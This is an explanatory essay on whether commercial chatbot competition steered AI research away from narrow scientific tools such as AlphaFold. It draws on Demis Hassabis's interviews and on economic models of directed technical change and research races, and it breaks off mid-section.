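# Does commercial chatbot deployment steer AI research away from narrow scientific tools?

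## The claim and its terms

Some critics, and at least one leading figure in the industry, hold that competition over commercial chatbots moved AI research towards general systems, which attempt almost any task a user gives them, and away from narrow scientific tools. Chatbots are general-purpose conversational products that companies sell or give to the public, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They became a mass-market product after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Narrow scientific tools are AI systems for one bounded scientific task, such as predicting the weather or the shape of a protein.

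The industry figure is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In 2025 he told *The Guardian* that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In an interview on 7 April 2026, transcribed by Versolexis, Cleo Abram read the remark back to him and asked what had been gained and lost through the change. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. In August 2026 he handed over daily management and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026) in the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网.

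His answer to Abram was more complicated than the remark. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have approached artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind) through a joint effort like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. They would have made sure they understood each step, even if that took a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, they would have used parts of the general technology to build specialised systems, so that people could have new medicines or materials before AGI arrived. He described the same plan at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, and said, "But then chatbots changed that". Transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models, had learned language from internet text far better than he expected. That made AI a product which companies could improve with engineering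 and money, and a "ferocious" competition followed.

Hassabis never wanted narrow tools in place of general AI. DeepMind's plan in 2010 was to build general intelligence and then use it on everything else. His complaint is about order and speed. He also ran one of the competitors, so he has a reason to describe the race as something that happened to him. His caution predates the race, though. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls an interview from November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, in which Hassabis argued against "moving fast and breaking things". That warning was about recklessness and doesn't show that he foresaw a loss to science. He also sees benefits in the change. He told Abram that competition had sped up progress and put near-frontier AI in everyone's hands, and that millions of users reveal things about a system that in-house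 testing misses.

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that the industry's convergence on chatbots reflects a choice to value "conversational generality over domain specificity". They contrast chatbots with AlphaFold and the weather model FourCastNet, which they treat as examples of an older tradition of specialised systems without a conversational interface. They also argue that as capital and talent gather around chatbots, alternatives become harder to obtain, so people rely on chatbots more. In their account, a few firms hold the chips, energy contracts and data, which makes it harder for newcomers to enter with a different product.

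Most of their paper is about harm to users, workers and the environment, and much less of it is about research. They say specialised systems are in decline but give no count of them, so the claim remains a hypothesis. They also object to the chat window and the general model behind it more or less together, although the two are separable. A company can put a chat window on a narrow tool, and a programmer can run a general model without any conversation.

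### AlphaFold, chatbots and agents

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold takes the amino acid sequence, written as a string of letters, and predicts the structure. It also gives a confidence score for each part, so biologists know which regions of the prediction to trust.

An average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, far too many to try one by one. Hassabis explains in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that the system instead learned the constraints on folding from about 150,000 structures, which structural biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades. It could then predict the structure of a protein outside that set in seconds. Within a year, DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science and, with the European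 Bioinformatics Institute, put the results in a free database.

AlphaFold only predicts a protein's structure. It cannot discuss the protein or assess whether it is worth studying. Even in drug discovery, the structure is a small part of the work, because someone must still find a compound that binds to the right place on the protein without affecting other proteins.

A chatbot takes in a message on almost any subject and replies with text, and often images too. It runs on a general-purpose model, which developers train to perform many unrelated tasks. A laboratory can check an AlphaFold prediction against a measured protein structure, but there is no comparable standard for the whole range of things people ask a chatbot, from tax questions to wedding speeches.

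An agent usually runs on the same kind of general-purpose model, but the user gives it a goal instead of a question. The agent takes an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, then chooses the next action based on the result, and continues for many steps with little human direction.

Two properties vary here, and the debate often merges them. Generality is how many tasks a system can do. Agency is how far it acts on its own. (Ghosh and colleagues also write a good deal about "agency", but they mean the control that people keep over their own dealings with AI, which is nearly the reverse.) All four combinations exist:

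| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Low agency** | AlphaFold, which returns one structure for one sequence and stops | A chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next |
| **High agency** | AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, choosing every move itself | An agent that, told to fix a fault in some software, reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass |

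AlphaGo pursued a goal through a hundred moves or more without help, but it could only play Go. Autonomy and generality now tend to appear together because companies build their agents on the models they first sold as chatbots, though a laboratory could have stopped at general systems that only answer questions. The distinction matters most for arguments about danger. When Hassabis told Abram that he worried about AI "going rogue", he was talking about systems that become both more capable and more autonomous, which fits the bottom right of the table much better than the top.

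### Four claims in one

The statement "Chatbots diverted AI from science" contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. *Commercial demand moves research towards general systems.* This is about the direction of research. It would be false if laboratories had put the same effort into general models with no customers in view.
2. *Narrow scientific tools lose by it.* General systems could draw in new people and new money and leave the toolmakers as they were, or better off.
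3. *Consumer chatbots are the cause.* A firm may build general models in order to sell software to other businesses, or because its founders wanted to build AGI from the start, as DeepMind's did. If either motive was enough, the same shift would have come without a popular chatbot.
4. *The shift raises risk.* This needs an argument that general systems or agents are more dangerous than bounded ones, or that the race to sell them makes developers careless. Hassabis makes the carelessness argument: he told his Stanford audience that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever takes more time over safety gives an advantage to whoever does not. A race of that kind could be dangerous whatever the firms were racing to build.

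The third claim is the easiest to overlook. A company that makes its money from tools for programmers is also under commercial pressure, but critics tend to write about "commercial pressure" and "chatbots" as if they were the same thing.

### Shares, numbers and the counterfactual

"Lose", in the second claim, can refer to a fall in the share of researchers who build narrow scientific tools or a fall in their number. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 60 of whom build such tools. Some years later it has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom build them. The share has fallen from 60% to 10%, but the number has grown by two thirds.

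Economists reserve the term "crowding out" for the stronger case, in which one activity shrinks in absolute terms because another has taken its people, money or computing power. That has not happened to these 100 researchers. A loss of share is a weaker finding, though it may still matter, for instance if students choose their subject by what most of the field is doing.

Even the rise from 60 to 100 does not show whether chatbots helped or hurt. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what laboratories would have built if no chatbot had succeeded commercially. The field might have stayed at 100 researchers with 60 on narrow tools, in which case the boom added 40. Or it might have doubled to 200 and kept its old proportions, with 120 on narrow tools. In that case the boom left 20 fewer people building them than there would have been, although their number never fell in any year.

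Hassabis's CERN is too idealized to serve as the counterfactual. It would have required rival companies, and probably governments, to agree on a slow common project, and ChatGPT's commercial failure would not have made them agree.

In a more modest alternative, transformers handle language just as well, but few people care to use the result. According to Hassabis, DeepMind and the other leading laboratories were already experimenting with language models before ChatGPT, and OpenAI itself thought of the release as something like a research experiment. Work on general systems would therefore have continued without the customers, but at a smaller scale, and commerce accounts only for that difference in scale. If language models had instead failed to work, far more of the shift would disappear, but the comparison would no longer isolate commercial demand.

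It is also uncertain how many more tools like AlphaFold could have been built. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that there should be twenty. In Hassabis and Manyika, he lists what makes a problem suitable for today's methods: an enormous space of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. He thinks many problems qualify. But protein folding had decades of careful public measurements, and a field without such data cannot get it just because AI researchers are available.

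### Rival explanations

Some of Demis Hassabis's remarks support the view that commercial chatbots harmfully divert research from narrow scientific tools. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that AI had entered an era of "full commercialization", in which a laboratory must divide its computing power between serving users and training new models. He also said that commercial pressure had made firms share less of their research, and he thought that the industry should do more work on new technologies for problems such as climate change. These drawbacks are real, but they fall well short of proving a diversion from scientific tools, because a chip that answers users' questions might otherwise have trained the next chatbot.

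Another explanation is technical success. Researchers go where methods work, and language needed fewer breakthroughs than even the optimists expected. A narrow project can also end because it succeeded. Google DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team, and Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, explains that the system had largely done what it was built to do and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. On this view, researchers moved because of a technical discovery, and chatbot sales are mostly a by-product of it. But that discovery made general models more interesting to study and easier to sell at nearly the same time, so timing alone cannot separate the technical cause from the commercial one.

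Hassabis has also defended the commercial side as a way to pay for science. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he says that hiring the people to create something like AlphaFold, and then giving it away, costs a great deal, and that doing more of it "requires us to be successful also on the commercial side". AlphaFold itself is an awkward example for him because Google paid for it before ChatGPT existed, when, as Albergotti notes, DeepMind worked without pressure to contribute to the company's profits. Science of this kind plainly needs a rich funder, but whether that funder has to sell chatbots depends on how much of the new revenue reaches scientific projects.

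The remaining answer is that general models are becoming the better scientific tools. In 2025, a general-purpose Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. If a general model can do a specialised model's work, counting narrow tools measures the wrong thing, because a biologist needs the protein structure and doesn't mind which kind of system predicted it. However, AlphaFold owed its accuracy to specialised data and design, and a model that is good at mathematics problems won't necessarily be good at predicting protein structures. Hassabis expects much from combining general models with the search methods of AlphaGo and its successors. If that works, many future scientific tools will be part general and part narrow, and anyone counting narrow tools will first have to decide how to classify them.

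## How profit directs research: the economic model

In the economic theory of directed technical change, profit determines which technologies researchers improve, as well as how fast they improve them. Economists developed the theory to study wages, medicine and energy, well before companies sold chatbots. It supports the claim that chatbots draw research away from narrow scientific tools only under certain conditions. Under others, a bigger market for one technology shifts research towards its rival.

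### From Hicks to Acemoglu

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of labour, capital and other inputs "is itself a spur to invention". When wages rise, inventors look for ways to save labour. Several economists tried to put this into equations in the 1960s, and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu describes the problem they faced in *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014). They assumed each firm chose the technology that cut its current costs fastest, which is not what a profit-seeking firm would do. But if they let firms maximise profit over time, the model no longer worked, because a firm that doubled its workers, machines and technology quality would more than double its output, leaving competing firms with no best size.

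Around 1990, Paul Romer and others solved this problem with models of growth in which inventors hold a monopoly on what they invent. Firms that use a technology take it as given, while inventors decide what to invent in pursuit of monopoly profit. Acemoglu in 1998 and Michael Kiley in 1999 extended this approach to a choice between technologies. They wanted to explain why new technology favoured educated workers just when such workers were becoming plentiful, since Hicks's reasoning suggests that inventors would economise on whatever is scarce. Part of the answer is that having more educated workers creates a larger market for the tools they use. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) named the two forces the price effect, which pulls research towards scarce things because they are expensive, and the market-size effect, which pulls it towards abundant ones because more people will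 use the result.

### Two sectors and a fixed number of scientists

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, uses a version of the model that also shows whether the market chooses well. It has two sectors, 1 and 2, which might be preventive and curative medicine, or clean and dirty energy. Final output, Y, combines what the two sectors produce, Y₁ and Y₂:

Y = (γ₁Y₁^r + γ₂Y₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (ε − 1)/ε

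The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each good counts towards final output, so a rise in γ₂ works like a rise in demand for good 2. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one good can replace the other. The goods are substitutes if ε is above 1, like coal and solar power, and complements if it is below 1, like cameras and film.

Each sector makes its good with machines and with workers who specialise in that sector. Acemoglu also includes natural resources, but they matter little here, and without them sector 2's output is

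Y₂ = N₂ × x₂^(1−β) × L₂^β

and sector 1's has the same form. L₂ is the number of workers in the sector, x₂ is how many machines of each type they use, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labour in production. N₂ is the number of machine types. It stands for the level of technology, and raising it is the purpose of research. A "machine" can be a drug or a computer program as easily as a lathe.

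Whoever invents a machine becomes its only efficient producer and charges (1 + μ)ψ for it, where ψ is the cost of making one more and μ is the markup. If the markup were any higher, imitators, who could make the same machine at a higher cost, would undercut the inventor. The profit on each type of machine in sector 2 is therefore π₂ = μ₂ψx₂.

The economy has a fixed number of scientists, S. Of these, S₁ work in sector 1 and S₂ in sector 2, and each scientist goes where the income is higher. Technology in sector 2 advances at the rate

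new machine types per year = η₂ × N₂^((1+δ)/2) × N₁^((1−δ)/2) × S₂

Here η₂ measures how productive scientists are in that sector. Path dependence, the tendency of past advances to make further advances in the same technology easier, is measured by δ, which lies between 0 and 1. Past work in the two sectors helps a scientist equally if δ is 0, and only past work in her own sector helps if δ is 1.

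### Market size against price

To see the two effects by themselves, suppose that the sectors have the same markup, the same weight in demand and equally productive scientists. The profit on a new machine in sector 2, relative to one in sector 1, is then

π₂/π₁ = (p₂/p₁)^(1/β) × (L₂/L₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices of the two goods. The last term is the market-size effect: twice as many workers buy twice as many machines. The term with the prices is the price effect, since people pay more for a machine when its product sells for more.

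The two effects work against each other, because more workers in sector 2 also produce more of good 2, which makes it cheaper. How much cheaper depends on a second elasticity, the one between the two groups of workers:

σ = 1 + β(ε − 1)

The elasticities σ and ε are easy to confuse. *Distorted Innovation* defines σ as αβε + 1 − αβ, where 1 − α is the weight of natural resources. Without resources, α is 1 and the definition becomes βε + 1 − β. Acemoglu (2024) gives the same formula in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The two elasticities are always on the same side of 1, but their sizes differ. If β is 0.8, a σ of 2 corresponds to an ε of 2.25, and a σ of 0.5 to an ε of 0.375.

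Once prices have adjusted, relative profit becomes

π₂/π₁ = (N₂/N₁)^(−1/σ) × (L₂/L₁)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is above 1, the exponent on market size is positive, and scientists earn more in the larger market. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and scientists earn more in the smaller market because the fall in the price of good 2 outweighs the gain from extra customers.

There are historical examples of both cases. During the American Civil War, the Union Navy's blockade cut Britain off from American cotton, and its mills turned to Indian cotton, which their machines could not spin well. Acemoglu cites work by Hanlon, who found a burst of patents for spinning machinery but no such burst for weaving. Inventors had worked on using the cotton that was now plentiful, as they would with σ above 1. Moscona found that after the Dust Bowl, the soil erosion that ruined much American farmland in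 the 1930s, innovation instead moved towards the crops that had suffered most, which fits a σ below 1.

A scientist choosing a sector also considers how easy it is to invent something there. By the innovation equation, she is (N₂/N₁)^δ times as productive in sector 2 as in sector 1. In the long run both sectors must pay her equally, so (N₂/N₁)^δ × π₂/π₁ = 1, and solving this for the technology ratio gives

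N₂/N₁ = (L₂/L₁)^((σ−1)/(1−δσ))

As a sector pulls ahead, its product gets cheaper, which drives scientists away, but its store of knowledge grows, which draws them in. If δσ is below 1, the price effect is eventually stronger and research continues in both sectors. If δσ is above 1, the knowledge effect is stronger, and from nearly any starting point only one of the technologies ends up advancing.

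### A market ten times larger

Suppose σ = 2, there is no path dependence, and the two sectors start equally advanced. The number of workers in sector 2 then rises to ten times the number in sector 1. At first the price effect multiplies relative profit by about 0.32 and the market-size effect multiplies it by 10, so a new machine earns 3.2 times as much in sector 2 and every scientist moves there. They stay until sector 2 is ten times as advanced as sector 1. At that point the price effect multiplies relative profit by 0.1, which exactly offsets the larger market.

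Other values of σ and δ give very different results:

| σ | δ | Exponent | Technology ratio, N₂/N₁ | Long-run share of scientists in sector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 100 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 24% |

The shares in the last column follow from the MIT lecture's condition that both technologies grow at the same rate in the long run, which requires S₂/S₁ to equal (N₂/N₁)^(1−δ). A little path dependence raises the technology ratio from 10 to 100 but the share of scientists only from 91% to 97%, so someone counting researchers would hardly notice the difference.

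In the last row, sector 2 has a market ten times larger, but its technology gets less than a quarter of the scientists. This need not hurt the workers in sector 2, because the goods are complements and progress in sector 1 makes good 2 more valuable. Acemoglu shows that when a group of workers becomes more plentiful, technology always shifts in a way that supports that group's relative wage, whichever sector the scientists go to.

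### Where the market chooses badly

Nothing so far implies that the market's choice is wrong. To judge it, Acemoglu imagines a planner who can assign scientists to sectors but cannot change any prices. The planner cares about all of society's output and about externalities, harms or benefits to others that the producer neither pays for nor is paid for. Dividing the planner's preferred technology ratio by the market's gives

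best ratio ÷ market ratio = ((μ₁/μ₂) × (1+μ₂)/(1+μ₁) × (1−τ₂)/(1−τ₁))^(σ/(1−δσ))

where τ₁ and τ₂ measure the harm that each technology does to outsiders, relative to its sector's share of output. A negative τ is a benefit.

Markups distort the choice because a scientist's income depends on the profit from her machine, and profit is a poor guide to what the machine is worth to everybody. Suppose the markup is 25% in sector 1 and 50% in sector 2, with no externalities. The expression in the outer brackets comes to 0.6. If σ is 2 and δ is 0, the exponent is 2, so the best technology ratio is only 36% of the one the market delivers. With δ at 0.25 the exponent is 4 and the figure drops to 13%. (A high markup also puts buyers off, which reduces the pull on scientists, though usually not by enough to reverse it.)

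Externalities have the same effect. If markups are equal but sector 2 causes external harm of τ = 0.1, the optimal ratio is 81% of the market ratio without path dependence and 66% with δ = 0.25. A small error in incentives changes the result more when the two technologies are easier to substitute for each other and when past research does more to ease future research.

Acemoglu lists three further reasons why research may go in the wrong direction. Scientists may prize one kind of breakthrough because it is exciting or good for their reputation. Technologies may affect inequality in ways the market ignores. And firms may fail to coordinate on a better approach, or may all back the same one. He concentrates on markups and externalities because economists can measure them, at least in principle, and because a government can correct them without knowing better than the market which technology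 will succeed. It is much harder to tell whether researchers' enthusiasm for an untested idea is a fad.

This is a reasonable way to choose, but it sets aside the distortion that Acemoglu illustrates with AI. He thinks that many AI researchers most admire systems that match human performance, and that this pushes the field towards automation and away from tools that help people work. He suggests representing such a fad as a mistaken belief about η, the productivity of research. If everybody believes that research in sector 2 is twice as productive as it is, then with σ at 2 and no path dependence, the technology ratio ends up four times as high as it would with correct beliefs. But the model doesn't explain where the mistake comes from, and customers may have nothing to do with it.

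### When a temporary push is enough

If research has gone in the wrong direction, a government might have to pay permanently to redirect it, or might need to pay only at the start. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) examine this question for clean and dirty energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In their model, a scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so a better machine gains more from each improvement. Past work on one type of energy doesn't help research on the other, which corresponds to a δ of 1. The expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is the product of the price effect, the market-size effect and the ratio of the two technology levels, adjusted for scientists' chances of success.

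In the model, dirty energy technology starts well ahead of clean. If the two kinds of energy are substitutes, that lead makes dirty research more profitable, so scientists keep extending it and the market never switches to clean research on its own. If the government subsidises clean research enough to attract the scientists, clean technology advances while dirty technology stands still. Eventually clean research becomes more profitable even without the subsidy, and the government can end it.

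Redirecting research this way works whenever ε is above 1, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that stopping the growth of pollution requires an ε of at least 1/(1 − α), where α is now the weight of machines in production. If machines have a weight of one third, the threshold is 1.5. The environment must also be in good enough condition to survive the transition. If ε is between 1 and the threshold, research stays clean after the subsidy ends, but growth in the rest of the economy keeps raising the output of dirty energy, so the government can never withdraw completely. If clean and dirty energy are complements, scientists go back to dividing their time between them as soon as the subsidy ends.

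The longer the switch to clean research is delayed, the more output it sacrifices, because dirty technology's lead grows in the meantime. Suppose the two technologies are such good substitutes that total output is the sum of their levels, and that scientists improve whichever technology they work on by 10% a period. If dirty technology is twice as advanced when the switch comes, clean research needs two periods to add as much output as dirty research would have added in one. If it is ten times as advanced, clean research needs eight.

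A temporary subsidy has a lasting effect only if δσ is above 1. In the 2023 model, when δσ is below 1, the effect wears off because the economy always returns to the same technology ratio. Acemoglu's estimates in that paper for automation, medicine and cars are all below 1. Likewise, a few years of extraordinary demand for chatbots could permanently set the course of AI research if δσ is above 1. Otherwise, research would drift back after the boom, though the boom might last a long time.

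### Fitting the model to AI

Let sector 1 be narrow scientific tools and sector 2 be general-purpose models, which reach most buyers as chatbots or agents. The scientists in the economic model represent AI researchers and the chips they need. The workers in sector 1 are specialists such as structural biologists and weather forecasters, and those in sector 2 are everyone whose work a general model can help with. The market for general models is clearly larger. If the two technologies are substitutes, the economic model supports the critics by predicting that research moves to general models. If δ is also high, research moves further than the difference in markets alone would suggest.

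Markups add to the incentive to work on general models. A company can charge for a chatbot, while AlphaFold's predicted structures are free. Economists call this higher appropriability, meaning the inventor can capture more of the value as revenue. If the markup on scientific tools is zero, every profit-seeking scientist in the economic model works on general models, whatever the value of σ. Somebody with another motive then has to pay for the tools, such as a government, a foundation or a company with profits from elsewhere.

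It is less obvious which symbol ChatGPT changed, but a rise in γ₂ represents the change better than a rise in L₂. The number of office workers was the same in December 2022 as in October, but companies had learned that people wanted a conversational product far more than anyone had expected. The distinction matters because a rise in γ₂ pulls research towards general models even if the two technologies are complements, although the pull is then much weaker. With β at 0.8 and no path dependence, doubling γ₂/γ₁ multiplies the technology ratio by 4.8 when σ is 2, but by only 1.3 when σ is 0.5.

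The rival explanation is that researchers moved because language models worked so well, which in the model is a rise in η₂. Doubling η₂/η₁ multiplies the ratio by 4 when σ is 2 and by 1.4 when σ is 0.5. Both explanations therefore predict the same movement of researchers, so we can't distinguish them by counting people or papers. To do that, we need a change in demand that is unrelated to how well the science is going.

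The mapping also requires a single value of σ, the elasticity of substitution, and AI may not have one. People use chatbots mostly for tasks that protein models can't do, such as writing speeches, so the question of substitution hardly arises for those uses. Within science, the answer probably varies by task. A general model that could predict protein structures accurately would be a substitute for AlphaFold, whereas one that helps a biologist run AlphaFold and interpret the output is a complement.

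Complementarity should protect tools that have a price, since the price effect draws researchers to whatever has become scarce. A drug company short of good predictions can offer more money for them. Climate scientists who would benefit from a better free model can't signal their need this way, so it affects research only if a funder notices.

### New people and new money

Acemoglu's model assumes a fixed number of scientists, so every researcher who works on general AI models is one fewer for scientific tools. Because this trade-off is assumed, the model cannot show that chatbots crowd out science. Acemoglu notes that it would be easy to let the number of scientists respond to pay, but he does not do so.

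Suppose a field of 100 researchers is split equally between general models and scientific tools, and the market for general models becomes ten times as large as the market for scientific tools. With σ = 2 and no path dependence, 91% of the researchers end up working on general models. If the field stays at 100, the number working on scientific tools falls from 50 to 9. To keep that number at 50, the field would have to grow to 550, or to more than 1,600 if δ = 0.25. A boom that brings in new researchers can therefore keep the number working on scientific tools from falling, but it has to be very large if the two technologies are good substitutes.

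Acemoglu begins his MIT lecture with a version of the model in which research uses money instead of scientists, and the amount of money can grow. The formula for the technology ratio is the same as before with δ set to 0, so the prediction about relative progress still holds. But this version doesn't predict a lasting loss, because a larger market for either technology raises the long-run growth rate of both.

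There is still a bad period on the way. Until the new ratio is reached, all research money goes to the technology with the growing market, because the high returns there raise the interest rate that every other project has to beat. A complete halt is an artefact of a model in which all money is interchangeable and moves at once. A milder squeeze seems quite plausible for AI, where the supply of chips and experienced researchers cannot expand overnight. (None of this allows for rivalry between firms, which can send them all into the same line of research for reasons of their own.)

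### Shared methods and general models as an input

In the lecture, Acemoglu justifies a δ of 1 for energy on the grounds that better solar panels do little for coal mining. In AI, a faster chip or a better way of training neural networks can serve both a chatbot and a weather model, which suggests a lower δ. But some knowledge stays within its field, such as the protein measurements that AlphaFold learned from, so δ is probably not zero.

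Shared methods soften the model's predictions. They reduce the response to market size and make permanent lock-in less likely, and they also make the remaining toolmakers more productive. In the example with 100 researchers, scientific tools lose 82% of their people, but their long-run rate of progress falls by only a little over 40% because those who remain can borrow from much more advanced chatbot research. If the field grew to 550 researchers and kept its 50 toolmakers, scientific tools would improve about three times as fast as before, even though their share of researchers would have fallen.

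General models may also do some of the research, by writing a toolmaker's code or searching the literature. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that most innovations' effect on productivity growth fades once everyone has adopted them, but that two kinds have long-lasting effects: general-purpose technologies and "inventions in the method of invention". If general models are of the second kind, then as well as being a rival sector, they raise η₁, the productivity of research on scientific tools, as they improve.

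A general technology may raise productivity in some fields more than in others, and so tilt the competition between two other technologies. *Directed technological change and general purpose technologies* gives an example from electricity and transport patents, where clean technologies draw on and benefit from AI and computing knowledge more than dirty ones do. General models might similarly speed up the parts of science that depend on code and text, while doing little for those that must wait for laboratory measurements.

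If general models help scientists in ways that nobody pays their developers for, τ₂ is negative. With equal markups, σ at 2, no path dependence and a τ₂ of −0.2, the planner would want general models to be 44% further ahead of scientific tools than the market puts them. Even without such a benefit, the planner's choice can differ from the market outcome because of shared knowledge. In the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu shows that a planner who looks ahead counts how each sector's discoveries will affect later research in the other, which individual scientists ignore. So the model alone does not imply that there is too much research on general models. That depends on whether the higher markup and any harms outweigh the unpaid benefits, all of which economists would have to measure.

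### When users can switch

The diversion is stronger if workers can choose between technologies. The 2023 model ties each group of workers to its own technology, but a biologist can use both a narrow tool and a chatbot. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models this kind of choice. A worker adopts an AI tool if it raises her output by more than she loses through the time spent supervising it. A small improvement in a tool can therefore cause a large jump in adoption when the tool is close to being worth using. The paper takes the tool as given and does not model how its developers respond to the market.

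The 2012 energy model supplies the missing half because its workers can move between clean and dirty production. When the two are substitutes, workers move to the more advanced technology, which enlarges its market and attracts more research. By the same logic, every scientist who finds a general AI model good enough shrinks the market for specialised tools and reduces the reward for improving them. This is harmful if the general model is only slightly better today and a narrow tool that nobody now has a reason to build would have overtaken it.

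## Why competing firms may crowd into one line of research

The two-sector model leaves out rivalry between firms. When several firms chase the same discovery, part of what the winner earns would otherwise have gone to a rival, and society gains nothing from that part. So competition can misdirect research even if every inventor receives the full social value of the invention.

### Racing for the quick discovery

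Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find two ways firms choose badly. They race towards easy discoveries of lower value, and they take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. Patents and prizes may not help, because the right correction depends on inventions that firms could have made but didn't.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates the race with two inventions in a pandemic. A vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment is worth 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value because each reduces the need for the other. Society therefore gets 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the treatment does, but the treatment is quicker to find.

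Suppose the treatment is four times as quick to find as the vaccine, there are two firms, and waiting costs nothing. After the first discovery, both firms compete for the other invention with equal chances. If both start on the vaccine, the two inventions earn 13 in total, 10 for the vaccine and 3 for the treatment, so each firm expects 6.5. If one firm switches to the treatment, it has an 80% chance of finishing first. It would then earn 6 plus an even chance at a vaccine now worth 5, or 8.5. If its rival finds the vaccine first, it has only an even chance at a treatment now worth 3, or 1.5. On average, the firm that switches gets 7.1 and the firm that stays with the vaccine gets 4.3.

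| Expected payoff to a firm that starts on | Rival starts on the vaccine | Rival starts on the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **The vaccine** | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| **The treatment** | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The treatment pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms choose it and each expects 5.5 instead of 6.5. Neither firm gains by switching to the vaccine alone, because its rival would probably win the quicker prize for the treatment and then still have an even chance of winning the vaccine prize.

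When two firms compete, each will abandon the vaccine only if the treatment is more than 2.5 times as quick, but with ten firms, about 1.7 times is enough. Since a richer market attracts more firms, Bryan and colleagues conclude that a field can speed up while heading in a worse direction. The speed is a benefit, and society may also prefer to have the quick invention first when delay is harmful and firms are few. Hassabis's CERN would have been a joint research venture, which they suggest as one remedy because it removes the reason to race.

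The example also assumes that each invention reduces the value of the other. This assumption only partly fits AI, because a better chatbot does not halve the value of knowing a protein's structure. It fits better when a company must choose between a quick upgrade to its chatbot and slower work on a more reliable system for the same customers.

### Too many people on the best problem

Crowding into one line of research can be efficient. In Bryan and Lemus's model, researchers lose nothing by switching projects and never duplicate each other's work, so society does best if everyone works on the most valuable project and then moves on to the next. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) point this out in *On the Direction of Innovation* and study what happens when researchers do hinder each other.

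In their simplest example, one researcher has a 3 in 8 chance of solving a problem, and two researchers working on the same problem have a 1 in 2 chance between them. Suppose one problem is worth 3 and another is worth 1.5, and somebody is already working on the first. A second researcher who joins that work raises the chance of success by 1 in 8, which is worth 0.375 to society. But she expects to earn 0.75, because half of her wins would otherwise have gone to her colleague. On the other problem she would expect to earn about 0.56, all of it new value. She therefore chooses the first problem, although society would gain more if she chose the second.

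The full model has a fixed number of researchers and many problems of known value. Researchers spread out until they earn the same on every problem, but the best allocation for society is the one where the last researcher on each problem adds the same value. The gap between what researchers earn and what they add depends on the elasticity of discovery, the percentage by which the chance of success rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5 everywhere, every researcher earns twice what she adds, and researchers are still divided among the problems in the best way for society. If it falls as the group grows, researchers in the biggest groups earn the most relative to what they add, and too many people work on the problems with the highest returns. The elasticity must fall eventually, because no chance of success can exceed 100%.

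Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that, for one family of problem values, the ideal allocation of researchers would produce up to about 20% more than the market does. They find the loss can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems after each success, because moving uses up resources and each success forces everyone else working on that problem to move. Competing researchers also rush to the best problems, even though a good problem left unsolved this year will still be there next year. Patents don't correct any of this because they grant rights over solutions, and nobody owns the problem itself.

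AI companies take customers from one another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. A leading model version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer versions from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses.

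The paper's estimates suggest that companies invest too little in better models, even though their race looks wasteful, at least if their rivals' plans stay fixed. An improvement takes profit from rivals equal to only about three quarters of the benefit that buyers receive without paying for it. The estimates compare more investment in general models with less, so they don't show whether the same money would do more good in scientific tools. OpenRouter's figures also leave out the companies' own chatbots.

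### Work that comes before its market

Until the early 2000s, nearly all research on road vehicles went into petrol engines, although many people expected a large market for alternatives. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, offers an explanation that doesn't assume a race. A scientist divides her time between a technology that people use now and one that may replace it. She can sell an improvement to the current technology at once, but she has to wait to sell an improvement to the alternative, and in the meantime somebody else may bring out a better version and take the whole market.

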